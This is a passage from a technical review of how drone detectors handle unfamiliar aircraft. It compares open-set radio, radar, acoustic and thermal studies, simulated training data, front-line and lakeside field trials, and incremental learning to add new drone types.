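| Study | Known and withheld classes | Openness | Known samples handled correctly | Withheld samples rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | 6 and 1 drone models | 4% | 93% (accepted as known) | 15% |
| Li and colleagues | 3, including background, and 1 | 7% | Not separately quoted | 90% |
| Gao and colleagues | 20, including background, and 5 | 6% | 95.1% | 96.1% |
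| Rostami and colleagues | 10 and 4 drone types | 9% | 76.0% | 74.0% |
| *Open-Set UAV Signal Identification Using Learnable Embeddings and Energy-Based Inference* | 4 and 6 aircraft of one model | 24% | 94.0% | 98.8% |

The test with the greatest openness had the highest rejection rate, so the number of new classes does not explain the differences between studies. Within a single study, GE-OSR's AUROC fell as expected when its developers increased openness by adding unknown aircraft, although it was still 96.62% with six. Differences between the studies' recordings evidently mattered more than openness.

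The experiments differ in which types they withhold, and the effect of that choice is hard to predict. Gao and colleagues' network rejected 98.8% of samples from the withheld Skydroid T10, even though it had trained on the T10's sibling, the T12. It did worst on the VBar, a remote-control system with no sibling among the known classes, rejecting 90.0% of samples. There are 42,504 ways to withhold five of the library's 24 drone classes, and Gao and colleagues report one. Liu and colleagues also used a single split, and they suggest choosing the withheld types at random as a next step.

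Signal strength also varied. Gao and colleagues used only the indoor recordings, which were made five metres from the receiver, and the nearest outdoor ones. They left out the medium and far distances because some of those signals were very weak or absent. Their 96% result therefore applies to strong signals. But a strong signal isn't enough by itself, since Gu and colleagues' confidence rule failed in an anechoic chamber.

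Known drones are easier to accept when all recordings share one receiver and room, so a tight boundary wrongly rejects fewer of them than it would at a new site. Zhao, Wang and colleagues, in *Few-shot Learning and Data Augmentation for Cross-Domain UAV Fingerprinting*, describe a severe domain shift in drone radio signals, which arises partly because a hovering aircraft keeps moving. In Gu and colleagues' chamber, a classifier trained only on stationary drones correctly identified 80% of transmissions from moving ones, against 96% when it was trained on both. Such changes could cause a rejection rule to reject known drones as new. Its rejection rate for unfamiliar types might even rise at a new site, but only because it was rejecting more signals of every kind.

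Known and withheld drones can differ in more than type even when they are recorded with the same equipment. If researchers split clips at random, leakage between the training and test sets helps the network accept the known drones, while the withheld drones come from recordings it has never encountered. The network could then score well on both groups by recognising recordings rather than drone types. The same problem arises if the library contains only one aircraft of each type, because the network may learn that aircraft's transmitter rather than its model. Researchers could check for both problems by adding a new recording of a known aircraft and a second aircraft of a known model to the test, both of which the system should accept.

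Some researchers also use unknown samples to tune the threshold. Gao and colleagues chose OpenMax's tail size on validation data to balance performance on known and unknown samples. This requires examples of unknowns, and they do not specify whether theirs were real or artificial. An operator has no recordings of future aircraft to use for tuning. A fairer design would set the threshold on one group of withheld types and measure the result on a separate group that had not been used before.

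### Custom-built aircraft

None of these experiments is known to have withheld a custom-built aircraft. Gu and colleagues, Li and colleagues and the GE-OSR study used only commercial models. Rostami and colleagues withheld four types from a library of commercial and hobbyist models but do not name them, and Liu and colleagues do not name the six they withheld.

DroneRFa contains a class labelled "DJI DIY", but Gao and colleagues put it among the known types and withheld the DJI Phantom 3, the VBar, two Futaba transmitters and the Skydroid T10. A hobbyist could fit receivers for some of these transmitters to a home-built airframe, so the results may offer some evidence about custom-built aircraft that use an unfamiliar commercial radio, but none about custom-built aircraft whose radio is already in the library.

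Withholding five types also tests only a small sample of the variety on the market. If researchers drew five types at random and a detector reliably rejected all of them, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that it would fail on no more than about 45% of types. The calculation doesn't apply to custom-built aircraft, because the five types aren't a random sample of that population. Gao and colleagues' library would allow a modest first test. Researchers could retrain the network without the "DJI DIY" class, then measure how often it rejects that class, labels it as another drone or labels it as background.

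## Studies that use simulated aircraft and signals

Engineers can simulate a drone type that nobody has recorded, whereas withholding a type from a detector's training data to test it later requires recordings of that type. A simulator calculates the picture, echo or radio signal that a given aircraft would produce. Engineers can lengthen a rotor's blades by a centimetre and leave the radar, the flight path and the noise unchanged, so any change in a detector's output must come from the blades. The labels are also exact and don't have to be added by hand, because the software places every aircraft.

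*Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) reviews two uses of synthetic data. Engineers can add it to the training set for variety, or they can test a finished detector on it, changing one factor at a time to find what makes it fail. The second use is more directly relevant to unfamiliar aircraft, but researchers have explored it much less.

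The main difficulty is the *synthetic-to-real gap*, a form of distribution shift in which a detector trained on simulated data performs worse on real data. For example, simulated images tend to vary less in fine detail than photographs, and a network may learn to rely on quirks that exist only in the simulation.

*Domain randomisation* is a common way to reduce this gap. For each training image, software picks the lighting, textures, background and pose at random from very wide ranges. The aim is to cover so many conditions that real ones fall somewhere among them, rather than to imitate a particular site. The network can't depend on any one background or kind of light because these keep changing. Hofmeijer and colleagues cite several studies in which more variation helped more than greater realism.

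### Simulated photographs

*SimD3* is a library of 178,639 images rendered in Unreal Engine 5, a video-game engine. Its developers built 15 drone models with four, six or eight rotors. Some are meant to resemble custom-built aircraft, and eight carry payloads. The developers also added eight bird models as distractors and varied the scenery, light, weather, colours and small details of shape.

They then trained two YOLO detectors, one with extra components that emphasise the informative parts of an image. That version did better, and the table gives its results.

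| Training images | Test images | Precision | Recall | mAP at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimD3 | SimD3 | 98.2% | 95.6% | 0.975 |
| SimD3 and DUT Anti-UAV | DUT Anti-UAV | 90.1% | 73.2% | 0.823 |
| SimD3 and DUT Anti-UAV | LRDD | 55.4% | 36.6% | 0.379 |
| SimD3 and DUT Anti-UAV | VisioDECT | 42.4% | 36.8% | 0.218 |

DUT Anti-UAV, LRDD and VisioDECT are all datasets of real photographs, but the detector was trained on images from DUT Anti-UAV only. On VisioDECT it missed 63% of the drones, and 58% of the boxes it drew were wrong.

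The detector that scored 0.975 was trained only on simulated images, while the one with the three lower scores was also trained on real photographs. Simulated images alone might therefore have transferred even less well. *SimD3* also gives no result for a detector trained only on DUT Anti-UAV, so the table can't show how much the simulated images helped.

These scores also do not measure the effect of unfamiliar aircraft. The developers used all 15 models in training and, as in most tests between libraries, much besides the aircraft changed. For instance, VisioDECT's images are at most 852 by 480 pixels, while SimD3's are 1,920 by 1,080. The developers could have run a cleaner test inside the simulator by leaving the custom-looking models out of training, rendering them in the same scenes as the other models, and comparing the detection rates.

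### Thermal images of familiar drones

The synthetic-to-real gap can be large even when the simulated and real aircraft are nearly the same. In *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery*, Liiv, Soodla and colleagues (2026) rendered 20,000 thermal-style images of three DJI drones (a Phantom, an Inspire and a Mavic). Their 3,000 real test images showed the same three product lines. The table gives results for the largest version of RF-DETR, a transformer-based detector. The stricter score averages over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

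| Training images | mAP at 0.5 | Stricter mAP |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 simulated | 0.880 | 0.463 |
| 100 real | 0.972 | 0.698 |
| 20,000 simulated, then 100 real | 0.976 | 0.713 |

Training on 100 real images produced better results than training on 20,000 simulated ones. The difference was much smaller at the lenient threshold, so the detector trained on simulated images found most of the drones but often drew inaccurate boxes around them. It still missed about 20% of the drones, compared with 7% for the detector trained on real images.

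Training on simulated images first and real ones second raised the stricter score by only 0.015. Liiv and colleagues ran each configuration once, so the difference could be chance. However, this training order helped all nine networks they tried, so it probably has some real benefit. *Performance Optimization of YOLO-FEDER FusionNet for Robust Drone Detection* (2025) lists this kind of fine-tuning among the common remedies for the gap between simulated and real images, along with training on a mixture of the two.

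Liiv and colleagues also cut out the drones from the simulated and real images and compared them using a general-purpose image network. The simulated drones were about as varied as the real test drones, but differed from them almost twice as much as the drones in the 100 real training images did. Real drones heat unevenly, while the simulated ones were nearly uniform bright shapes. A measure of how much the brightness gradients vary within each drone was more than four times higher for the real ones. The simulation also left out automatic gain control.

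An accurate 3D model of a new aircraft is therefore not enough to produce its thermal signature. The gap between simulated and real data varies between studies, though. Rana, Petrunin and colleagues (2024) report in *Drone Detection using Deep Neural Networks Trained on Pure Synthetic Data* that a Faster R-CNN detector trained only on simulated data transferred to real data. In Liiv and colleagues' thermal tests, the same kind of detector scored only 0.287 on the stricter measure after training on simulated images, so the choice of network alone doesn't determine the size of the gap.

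### Rotor echoes without labels

Radar echoes are easier to simulate than photographs in one respect, because a short formula links a rotor to its Doppler spread. Bauw and colleagues used this in 2022 to test whether a detector trained only on familiar rotor patterns could recognise a new one.

The simulated surveillance radar had a rotating antenna, which left little time to examine any one target. It transmitted at 5 GHz in bursts of 64 pulses, at 50,000 pulses a second. Each burst gave a spectrum of 64 frequencies about 781 Hz apart. That spacing corresponds to a speed difference of about 23 metres a second by the Doppler formula, so a hovering drone and one approaching at 10 metres a second could fall into the same frequency bin. Each sample consisted of 64 consecutive spectra.

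The four classes of target had one, two, four or six rotating blades. Blade length, rotation rate, flight speed and noise varied at random in the same way within every class, so the classes differed only in their number of blades, which no library of real recordings could guarantee.

Bauw and colleagues trained each method only on samples from one class, which they treated as normal. They then scored test samples from all four classes by how unusual they appeared. In a second test, the normal data combined two classes, with nothing to indicate that there were two.

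Some of the methods, including the isolation forest and the local outlier factor, used no neural network. An isolation forest splits the data at random and treats a sample as unusual if a few splits separate it from the rest. The local outlier factor compares the density of data around a sample with the density around its neighbours. These methods worked best on covariance matrices, which record how signal strengths at different frequencies vary together.

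The main neural method, Deep SVDD, trains a network Φ to place normal samples close to a fixed centre *c*. Apart from a penalty on large network weights, it minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert\Phi(x_i)-c\rVert^2,$$

where *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the normal training samples. A test sample's distance from *c* is then its unfamiliarity score. One risk is that the network learns to place every possible input at *c*, which would make this sum zero but detect nothing. Bauw and colleagues used a low learning rate to help prevent that.

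They also tried giving the network some examples of anomalies. In one version, they made these by rotating normal samples as if they were pictures. In another, they used real samples from one of the other classes, equal in number to 1% of the training set. Training added the inverse of each anomaly's squared distance from the centre to the quantity being minimised, which pushed the anomalies away from the centre. An anomaly at a distance of 0.5 adds 4 to this quantity, while one at a distance of 2 adds only 0.25.

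The table gives the average AUROC, for which guessing would score 50%.

| Method | One normal class | Two normal classes |
|---|---|---|
| One-class support vector machine on spectra | 49.2% | 45.5% |
| Isolation forest on covariance matrices | 66.9% | 61.2% |
| Local outlier factor on covariance matrices | 78.4% | 73.6% |
| Deep SVDD | 83.0% | 78.3% |
| Deep SVDD with rotated samples | 86.8% | 83.9% |
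| Deep SVDD with known anomalies | 93.9% | 93.5% |
| Deep SVDD with both | 95.1% | 93.9% |

Deep SVDD's score of 83% means that it still ranked a normal sample as more unusual than one from another class in about one pair in six. Yet Bauw and colleagues note that a person with no expertise could easily tell the four classes apart by eye. The radar data therefore contained enough information to separate the classes, but the network did not use all of it because it was trained without examples of the other classes.

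The known anomalies raised the average from 83% to 93.9%, but they also made the task easier, because one of the three other classes was no longer new. If all three had been equally hard at first, perfect performance on that one class would have raised the average only to about 89%, so the examples probably helped the network recognise the two remaining classes as well. A site that has recorded even one kind of unfamiliar aircraft might benefit in the same way.

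Two features of the design limit how well the results apply to small drones. Bauw and colleagues kept the version of each network that scored best on validation data, and calculating that score requires samples of the supposedly unknown classes. The simulated rotors also turned only 450 to 650 times a minute, about a tenth as fast as those on the quadcopter that Rahman and Robertson describe.

### Withheld types in a simulated 5G radar

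A more recent radar study more directly addresses new drone types. In *Physics-Informed Generative Augmentation for Open-Set UAV Classification via 5G Micro-Doppler*, Kulhandjian and Aslanyan (2026) simulated a receiver that uses echoes of 5G phone signals instead of its own transmitter. They modelled a bird and five types of aircraft. In successive tests they withheld a racing quadcopter, then also the six-rotor DJI Matrice 600, then also a fixed-wing drone. The samples they call "real" also came from a simulator, so the study doesn't test transfer to actual recordings.

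One study enlarged its training set with spectrograms from a generative network. One version of the network received only a class name. The other received the number of rotors and blades, the blade length and the rotation rate, and its training penalised spectrograms that contradicted those numbers. For example, the spectrogram of a two-blade rotor turning 80 times a second had to show a pattern repeating 160 times a second.

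The system draws a boundary around the known classes, flags samples that fall outside it, and sorts those samples into groups. With two types withheld, the physics-based version sorted well, scoring 0.92 on a scale where 1 is a perfect grouping and 0 is what chance would give. The version based on class names scored 0.07.

The flagging did not work. The physics-based version had an AUROC of 24.5% with one type withheld, 48.9% with two and 56.4% with three, where chance is 50%. With only the racing drone withheld, the system rated it as more familiar than a known target in about three out of four comparisons. Kulhandjian and Aslanyan treat the grouping score as the key result, but in use the grouping step would receive only the samples that the first step had flagged, so an operator would rarely learn that a new type had appeared.

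The physics also contributes less than the comparison between the two generators suggests. In a separate test with the same two types withheld, a network trained without any generated spectrograms had a grouping score of 0.970, compared with 0.965 for the physics-based version. The physics-based generator preserved the separation that the network achieved without generated spectrograms, while the class-name generator made it worse.

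The grouping score fell to 0.54 when three types were withheld. Kulhandjian and Aslanyan attribute this to the fixed-wing drone, whose blade-passing rates overlap with those of the DJI Phantom 4. But the cause remains unclear, because the Phantom was one of the known types in that test and the rates of the three withheld types don't overlap with one another.

The network may also have already trained on patterns much like those of the withheld types. Before the main training, it learned from about 100,000 simulated spectrograms covering one to six rotors, blades of 5 to 25 centimetres and rotation speeds of 50 to 300 turns a second. All three withheld types fall within those ranges, yet the system could not reliably flag them.

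### Finding a radio burst and naming its source

The results for radio are more encouraging, but the task is narrower. In *An Enhanced End-to-End Framework for Drone RF Signal Classification* (2025), Basak and Becquaert of the Belgian Royal Military Academy trained a YOLO network only on synthetic radio signals. They report that it accurately found signals from drones it had not encountered. A second network then classified drone signals with 99.29% accuracy when the signal was no stronger than the noise, but that figure isn't a detection rate for unseen drones.

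A detector finds a burst by locating the part of a spectrogram that stands out from the noise and marking where it starts and stops in time and frequency. Many kinds of radio produce such bursts. Engineers can simulate bursts of almost any duration, bandwidth and strength without knowing which drones will use them, so a new drone's bursts are likely to resemble some of the training examples.

Identifying the source of a signal requires features that distinguish one transmitter from another. If a new drone sends 2-millisecond bursts and the synthetic training set contained bursts of 1 to 10 milliseconds, the first network may box the new bursts correctly, but it would also box similar bursts from a household device. Unless the signal has a feature that marks it as a drone's, the system can detect the transmission but can't tell whether it came from an aircraft.

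The doctoral thesis *Drone Detection and Classification using Artificial Intelligence based RF Sensing* describes a system that detects a signal, checks in a separate step whether it is known or new, and then classifies it by protocol. This check needs a rejection rule like those researchers have tested on withheld drone types.

Outside drone detection, too, a model can describe a signal correctly but misidentify it. *RF-Analyzer* (Bara, Bariah and colleagues, 2026) tested RF-GPT, a vision-language model that had learned about radio entirely from synthetic spectrograms, on real recordings of broadcast, mobile-phone, Wi-Fi and other signals. Its answers were marked on five properties, such as the signal's width and whether it was continuous. RF-GPT scored four or five out of five on the ordinary recordings, but it identified an FM radio broadcast as a satellite television signal and often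 named the wrong mobile-phone standard.

The marking was sometimes generous. One sample answer described pulsed signals at 433 MHz as continuous, but its listed score was five out of five. RF-GPT scored only two on a Bluetooth mouse inside a shielding bag, where it misidentified the faint bursts as two overlapping signals. Bara and colleagues suggest adding weak, narrow signals to the synthetic training data.

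A system can also compare signals without classifying them. *Approaching domain generalization with embeddings for robust discrimination and recognition* (Henneke and Kurth, 2025) trained a network on signals from synthetic wireless protocols. The network's embeddings accurately distinguished real signals that were not in its training data. Such embeddings could help a site recognise that an unfamiliar transmitter has returned, but someone would still have to establish that it belongs to a drone.

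### Variations outside the simulator

A simulator could supply all four combinations of known or unfamiliar aircraft and familiar or new conditions, which real collections rarely do. SimD3 provides part of this by showing the same scenes and aircraft under different amounts of fog and snow. But none of these studies measured all four combinations. Bauw and colleagues came closest to isolating the aircraft's effect, but only for one property, the number of blades.

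Randomising a simulator's settings varies only the properties that have settings. Liiv and colleagues varied how brightly their simulated drones glowed, but each drone glowed almost evenly, so more images from the same simulator would not have included unevenly heated drones. They found the problem by comparing the images with real recordings. The two radar simulations likewise describe an aircraft by a few numbers for its rotors and movement, so tests on simulated echoes will miss any other way a custom-built drone differs. Hofmeijer and colleagues conclude that widely varied training does not guarantee that a detector will perform robustly, because nobody can anticipate every condition it will meet.

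A poor result in simulation is often more informative than a good one. Kulhandjian and Aslanyan's system failed to flag new types even though it was trained and tested on the same kind of simulated data, and real recordings would probably have made the task harder. A high score would not have shown how well the system would work with a real receiver.

Researchers can check a simulator by simulating aircraft they have already recorded, then comparing a detector's errors on the simulations and the recordings. Hofmeijer and colleagues cite work in which simulated tests reproduced many of the trends found in real ones. If the errors matched, predictions about new aircraft would be more credible, but only recordings of those aircraft could confirm them.

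## Recordings from places where detectors are used

Recordings made where detectors operate contain real aircraft along with the surrounding weather, machinery and voices, so they can expose problems that nobody thought to simulate. In *Acoustic UAV Detection in Battlefield Scenarios* (2026), Vilhurin, Sydorskyi and Shevtsov tested acoustic detectors on recordings from the Ukrainian front line. All three are affiliated with Zvook, the company that supplied the recordings.

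These recordings come from two kinds of microphone. Some are mounted on communication towers, 10 to 40 metres up, where they pick up wind, animals and mechanical vibration. Others stand about a metre above the ground near the front line, where they pick up speech, music and machinery. The tower microphones recorded long-range drones, jets, helicopters and propeller planes. Small drones, the detector's targets, appear only in the ground-level recordings.

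The team cut the recordings into nine-second clips, and people labelled each clip by hand. The main training set has about 68,000 clips, but only 441 of them (0.65%, or 1.1 hours of sound) contain small drones.

The training clips came from controlled field tests outside combat zones. The validation clips, which the team used to tune its models, were recorded in winter, both in field tests and in combat zones. The test clips were recorded in spring at new locations, all in combat zones. The team kept all clips from one continuous recording in the same set, which prevents the leakage that inflates scores on DroneRF.

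### Missed drones in spring

The baseline detector had an F1 score of 91.4% on the winter clips and 49.8% on the spring ones. Its recall fell from 84.1% to 34.6%, and its precision fell from 100% to 88.8%. It missed about 1,660 of the 2,545 small-drone clips in the spring set and raised about 110 false alarms.

An operator on site could investigate those 110 alarms and learn that they were false. The misses would leave no record, so a day without alarms would look the same whether the detector had missed many drones or none. Vilhurin and colleagues could count the misses only because people had listened to the clips and labelled them independently of the detector. They counted missed clips rather than missed drones.

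### Changes to the training

The team then changed the baseline step by step. Each row of the table adds a change to the row above unless otherwise noted, and the last three columns are for the spring test.

| Version | Winter F1 | Spring F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-level clips only | 17.0% | 17.4% | 87.7% | 9.7% |
| Baseline, both microphones | 91.4% | 49.8% | 88.8% | 34.6% |
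| Weight averaging | 96.2% | 59.7% | 87.2% | 45.3% |
| Noise mixing | 83.2% | 75.6% | 74.4% | 76.9% |
| Masking of loud parts | 90.6% | 75.2% | 78.1% | 72.5% |
| Frequency projector | 96.1% | 77.8% | 92.7% | 67.1% |
| PCEN instead of the usual spectrogram | 96.1% | 77.9% | 92.2% | 67.5% |
| Full training set | 97.1% | 78.6% | 84.3% | 73.6% |
| Ensemble of two models | 98.2% | 82.2% | 92.7% | 73.9% |

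Adding the tower recordings, which contain no small drones, raised the spring F1 score from 17.4% to 49.8%. Vilhurin and colleagues attribute the gain to the other aircraft in the recordings. These aircraft make sounds in similar frequency bands to small drones, so the network has to learn finer differences than loudness. But the tower recordings also added 50,000 clips of background noise, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the aircraft from that of the noise.

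Weight averaging combines the network's weights from several points in training, which smooths out swings between passes through the data. Noise mixing adds background sound from either microphone to the training clips without changing their labels. Masking replaces up to a second of a clip's loudest part with noise, so the network has to use fainter parts of the drone's sound. The frequency projector learns how to combine frequency bands, instead of averaging them as the baseline did. PCEN, or per-channel energy normalisation, adjusts the gain in each frequency band to suppress steady noise such as wind.

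Noise mixing brought the largest gain after the baseline, raising the spring test score by 15.9 points. But it lowered the winter score by 13 points, so a developer who looked only at that score would probably have dropped it. The winter clips came partly from the same sort of controlled field tests as the training clips, which may be why a detector less prepared for combat zones scored higher on them.

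The later steps added only about three points to the best single model's F1 score, and they mostly replaced one kind of error with another. The version with noise mixing missed about 590 drone clips and raised about 670 false alarms. Adding masking and the projector cut false alarms to about 130 but increased misses to about 840. The two versions have nearly equal F1 scores, although a site's operators might strongly prefer one of them. Setting the false-positive rate first, as Reuter and colleagues did, avoids this ambiguity.

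More data of the same kind helped little. The full training set has 4,648 small-drone clips, over ten times as many as the main training set, but using it raised the PCEN model's score by only 0.7 points and lowered the score with the usual spectrogram by 0.7 points. The extra clips also came from controlled field tests, so they probably didn't represent the noise and aircraft of the combat zones well.

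The ensemble combines a model that uses PCEN with one that uses the usual spectrogram. The two make different mistakes, so the ensemble did better than either alone. Trained on the smaller set, it still scored 81.1%, while Zvook's earlier ensemble, trained on the full set, scored 69.1%.

Even the best version missed about a quarter of the drone clips. The threshold may have caused some of those misses. The ensemble had an AUROC of 97.2% for drones that listeners judged to be near or at medium distance, and 93.8% for distant ones. It therefore scored most drone clips higher than most other clips, and a lower threshold would have caught more drones but also caused more false alarms.

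The ensemble's precision of 92.7% is also a poor guide to daily use, because half of the ground-level test clips contain a drone. At a ground-level site where only one clip in a hundred did, about 11% of the ensemble's alarms would be correct if all of its roughly 150 false alarms in the test came from the ground-level microphones, and about 72% if they were spread evenly over the tower and ground-level clips. The overall precision doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

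### Outside models on the same test

Vilhurin and colleagues also tested three models developed elsewhere, without retraining them. AST-Drone, a publicly available audio transformer already adapted to drones, scored 55.4%. The small audio network from *TRIDENT* (2025), a system that combines three sensors, scored 19.3%. SAM Audio, a general model that isolates whatever sound a written prompt describes, scored 4.5%. It is by far the largest of the three, with 5.8 billion parameters, but had no drone training.

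This comparison is somewhat unfair to the outside models. The task was to separate small drones from everything else, and 60% of the test clips contain the long-range drones that the tower microphones recorded. A general drone detector that flagged one of these clips would have correctly detected a drone, but the test would count it as a false alarm. This may explain much of SAM Audio's score, since it flagged about 68% of the clips without small drones but only 34% of those with them. The mismatch matters less for the other two models because they raised far fewer false alarms, and *TRIDENT*'s network found only 15% of the small drones in any case.

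AST-Drone's results also help to explain the baseline's failure. AST-Drone detected 63.1% of small drones in the winter clips and 63.6% in the spring clips, so the spring drones can't have been much harder to hear in general. The baseline did far better than AST-Drone in winter and far worse in spring. Much of its winter advantage probably came from how closely the winter clips resembled its training recordings.

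### Telling the microphones apart

*Adversarial validation* checks for distribution shift by training a classifier to tell which of two sets a recording comes from, much as Ben-David and colleagues did to estimate divergence.

Vilhurin and colleagues applied the check to background clips, which contained no aircraft, from the two kinds of microphone. A classifier built like their baseline told the microphones apart with an AUROC of 99.99% on the winter clips and 97.1% on the spring clips. It may have relied on the hardware's frequency response, but the microphones also stood at different heights in different surroundings, so speech or machinery in a clip could have been enough to identify the microphone.

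With the improved training setup, the same check gave 69.1% on the spring clips but still 99.7% on the winter ones. Vilhurin and colleagues take the lower figure as a sign that many clips had become less distinguishable by microphone. However, the improved setup mixes noise from both microphones into the training clips, which may just have made it harder to learn which microphone was which. In the improved detector's own embeddings, 96% to 98% of a background clip's nearest neighbours still came from the same kind of microphone, about the same share as in the baseline's.

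A detector could exploit this difference, because every small drone in the data was recorded by a ground-level microphone. A program that identified the microphone perfectly and flagged all the ground-level clips, and only those, would find all 2,545 small drones in the spring test and raise 2,549 false alarms. Its F1 score would be 67%, higher than that of the baseline or AST-Drone, without using the sound of the drones. The baseline's recall is too low for it to have worked this way, but the microphone difference could still have made the task easier for any model trained on these recordings. Scoring models on the ground-level clips alone would remove that advantage.

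### Season, place and aircraft

The spring test differed from the training data in season, place and fighting conditions, and perhaps in the drones themselves. Because these changed together, nobody can tell how much of the lost recall each one caused.

The background changed with the season. In the baseline's embeddings, about 99% of the nearest neighbours of a ground-level background clip came from the same season. For the target sounds it was only 75%, and the team suggests that these may not have shifted with the season at all. But the baseline detected 84% of small drones in winter and 35% in spring, so the spring clips must have differed in some way that affected its decisions. A measure that averages over the whole embedding can miss a change in the few features that matter most for detection.

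New aircraft could be part of the explanation, but the labels are too broad to confirm it. First-person-view drones, camera quadcopters and larger multirotors share a single "small drone" label because listeners often can't tell them apart. A recall of 74% could mean that the detector finds about three-quarters of the clips of every type, or that it finds nearly all clips of the common types and almost none of a few unfamiliar ones. To find out which, the team would need to identify the aircraft in each clip, perhaps from wreckage, video or flight logs.

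Labels from listeners also leave out any drone that nobody heard. The recall figures therefore apply to audible drones and may overstate the share of all passing drones that a detector would find. People are good at hearing a target sound in noise, though. *Neuroanatomy-Informed Brain–Machine Hybrid Intelligence for Robust Acoustic Target Detection* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites the team's earlier experiment, in which listeners' ability to detect a target sound held steady when the noise was 10 decibels stronger. However, the participants listened through headphones, and a tired annotator working through hundreds of hours of front-line sound might do worse.

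A harder background can also make a camera system miss familiar aircraft without any sign of failure. In *Spatio-Temporal Feature Fusion for Anti-UAV Detection*, recall was 95% against open sky and 67% against mountains, while precision fell only from 98% to 96%.

### A radio detector beside a lake

An older radio field test by Glüge, Nyfeler and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Low-Cost Drone Detection and Classification in Low SNR Environments*, allows a direct comparison between laboratory and field. They recorded drones and remote controls in an anechoic chamber, then mixed the signals with Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and artificial noise to train networks on six transmitter classes and a noise class.

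Their first classifier, from an earlier study, worked in the laboratory but not in practice. Each input lasted about 1.2 milliseconds, but the transmitters sent short bursts with long gaps between them, so when the classifier ran continuously, it detected a drone during each burst and classified the gaps as noise. For the new study, they lengthened the input to about 75 milliseconds.

In one field test, the receiver stood on the shore of Lake Zurich and the transmitters were mounted on a wooden pole at four points along a boardwalk, 110 to 670 metres away. For each point, the antenna was aimed towards the transmitters, then sideways, then away from them. Balanced accuracy, the average recall over all classes, was 93% to 94% in the laboratory and 79% to 81% at the lake.

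The real loss may be larger than those 13 or so points. The laboratory average includes signals so faint that the networks were close to guessing, but accuracy was 100% when the signal was at least about half as strong as the noise. Glüge and colleagues believe the signals at the lake were not faint enough for accuracy to collapse. If most of them were strong, the lake result should be compared with a laboratory accuracy nearer 100%.

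Unlike the front-line detector, this one had its highest error rate on recordings without an active transmitter. With the antenna facing the boardwalk, the simplest network flagged 95.8% of the recordings with an active transmitter, but also 44.6% of those without one. In the other two directions, it flagged about 85% of the recordings with a transmitter and 8% to 17% of those without. Glüge and colleagues suggest that someone may have been flying a drone on the far side of the lake, in which case some of the apparent false alarms were correct detections. The recordings without a transmitter total only about three minutes across all three directions, so a single unknown device could have had a large effect.

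All the transmitters at the lake belonged to types in the training data, so this test measures the effect of new surroundings on familiar signals. It involved no flying aircraft and left unknown drones to future work. *From Lab to Field Trials* (2026) reports that its proposed radio classifiers outperformed conventional models in field tests with strong interference. That result is useful for choosing a model, but even the best model may have lost much of its laboratory accuracy in the field.

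Repeating a test at several sites would help to separate the effect of the location from that of the transmitter. The Royal Military Academy's *NATO IST-SET-204 RF measurement campaign in Aveiro, Portugal* describes how teams from several NATO countries recorded drone signals in October 2025 at a military base, on a university campus and near a city centre. If the teams flew the same drones at all three sites, comparing a detector's scores across the sites would show how much they fall as the surroundings become busier.

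### Identical scores offline, opposite failures live

The live trials in *Compact convolutional neural networks for AI-based drone detection system* show that a laboratory score may be of little help in predicting which kind of error a detector will make. The researchers trained 18 small networks to recognise a drone's analogue video signal. All 18 were at least 99% accurate offline, when tested on chunks of the same two short recordings used for training. The researchers then connected each network to a live receiver and switched a different video transmitter on and off, testing 500 segments in each state.

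| Behaviour in the live test | Number of networks |
|---|---|
| Missed every drone segment and raised no false alarms | 6 |
| Flagged every drone segment and all or nearly all of the others | 4 |
| Made no errors | 3 |
| Something in between | 5 |

MobileNetV2, which had the highest offline accuracy, found only 104 of the 500 drone segments and raised 64 false alarms. An older method that looks for repetition in the signal, without a neural network, made no errors but was slower. *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* predicts that a detector bought because of test scores inflated by data leakage will perform near chance in a new environment. Half of the networks in the live test did no better than chance, although that test changed the transmitter as well as the setting.

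The developers attribute the differences to the networks' depth and width, but a network with 1,077 adjustable values made no errors, while one of nearly the same size, with 929, missed every drone segment. The trial also covered only one transmitter in one position. Its 1,000 segments contain about a minute of signal, so they amount to a single comparison between "on" and "off" rather than a thousand separate tests.

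Some of the failures were due only to the threshold. One network flagged all 1,000 segments, but its AUROC was 100%, meaning it scored every drone segment higher than every segment without a drone. The developers had set its threshold on the offline data, which made it too low for the live signal. A higher threshold would have removed every error. The six networks that missed every drone segment had an AUROC of 50%, so no threshold could have usefully separated drone segments from the rest.

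A site could check for false alarms by running the detector for a while with no drone nearby and counting the alarms. The six silent networks would pass that check with no alarms, so exposing their failure requires a test with a real transmitter. A familiar transmitter is enough to reveal a failure this complete, but passing that test would not show that the detector also works on unfamiliar aircraft.

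## Experiments on adding a new type after it has been seen

After a detector flags an aircraft as unknown, someone still has to add it to the detector's library, which can take months. Until then, the detector flags every later flight as unknown or misses it. Barton (2025), in *DSEI 2025*, reports that the Danish company MyDefence updates its built-in radio library about every three months. Its chief executive, Dan Hermansen, said recording and processing a single aircraft can take a month, because the signature varies with height, range, bandwidth and frequency hopping. If that work takes a month and starts on the day an aircraft first appears, the entry reaches customers about two and a half months later on average. Security procedures and deliveries to conflict zones can add to the delay. According to C-UAS Hub's glossary, most counter-drone systems built around passive radio sensors rely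 on libraries of this kind.

Software could shorten the delay by learning to recognize the new aircraft from the rejected signals. It would have to group the signals that come from the same type of aircraft, then add that type to the classifier without making it worse at recognizing the types it was trained on.

### Forgetting, replay and few-shot learning

*Incremental learning* adds new classes to a trained network without retraining it from scratch. Full retraining requires the whole library, which a site may not have. Training on the new type alone requires far less data, but it usually causes *catastrophic forgetting*, a sudden loss of accuracy on the old types.

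The arithmetic of the softmax explains much of this. For a training sample of class *y*, the usual loss is *L* = −log *p*ᵧ, and its derivative with respect to the score of any other class *k* is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_k}=p_k .$$

This derivative is always positive, so training lowers the corresponding score. If every training sample comes from a new type, every step lowers the old types' scores and none raises them. The same weights also process recordings of the old aircraft, so the old types' scores fall on those recordings too. A network can reach perfect accuracy on such a training set without ever predicting an old type.

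*Replay* mixes stored examples of the old types into the training data. For these examples, the derivative for the correct old class's score is *p*ᵧ − 1, which is negative, so training raises that score again.

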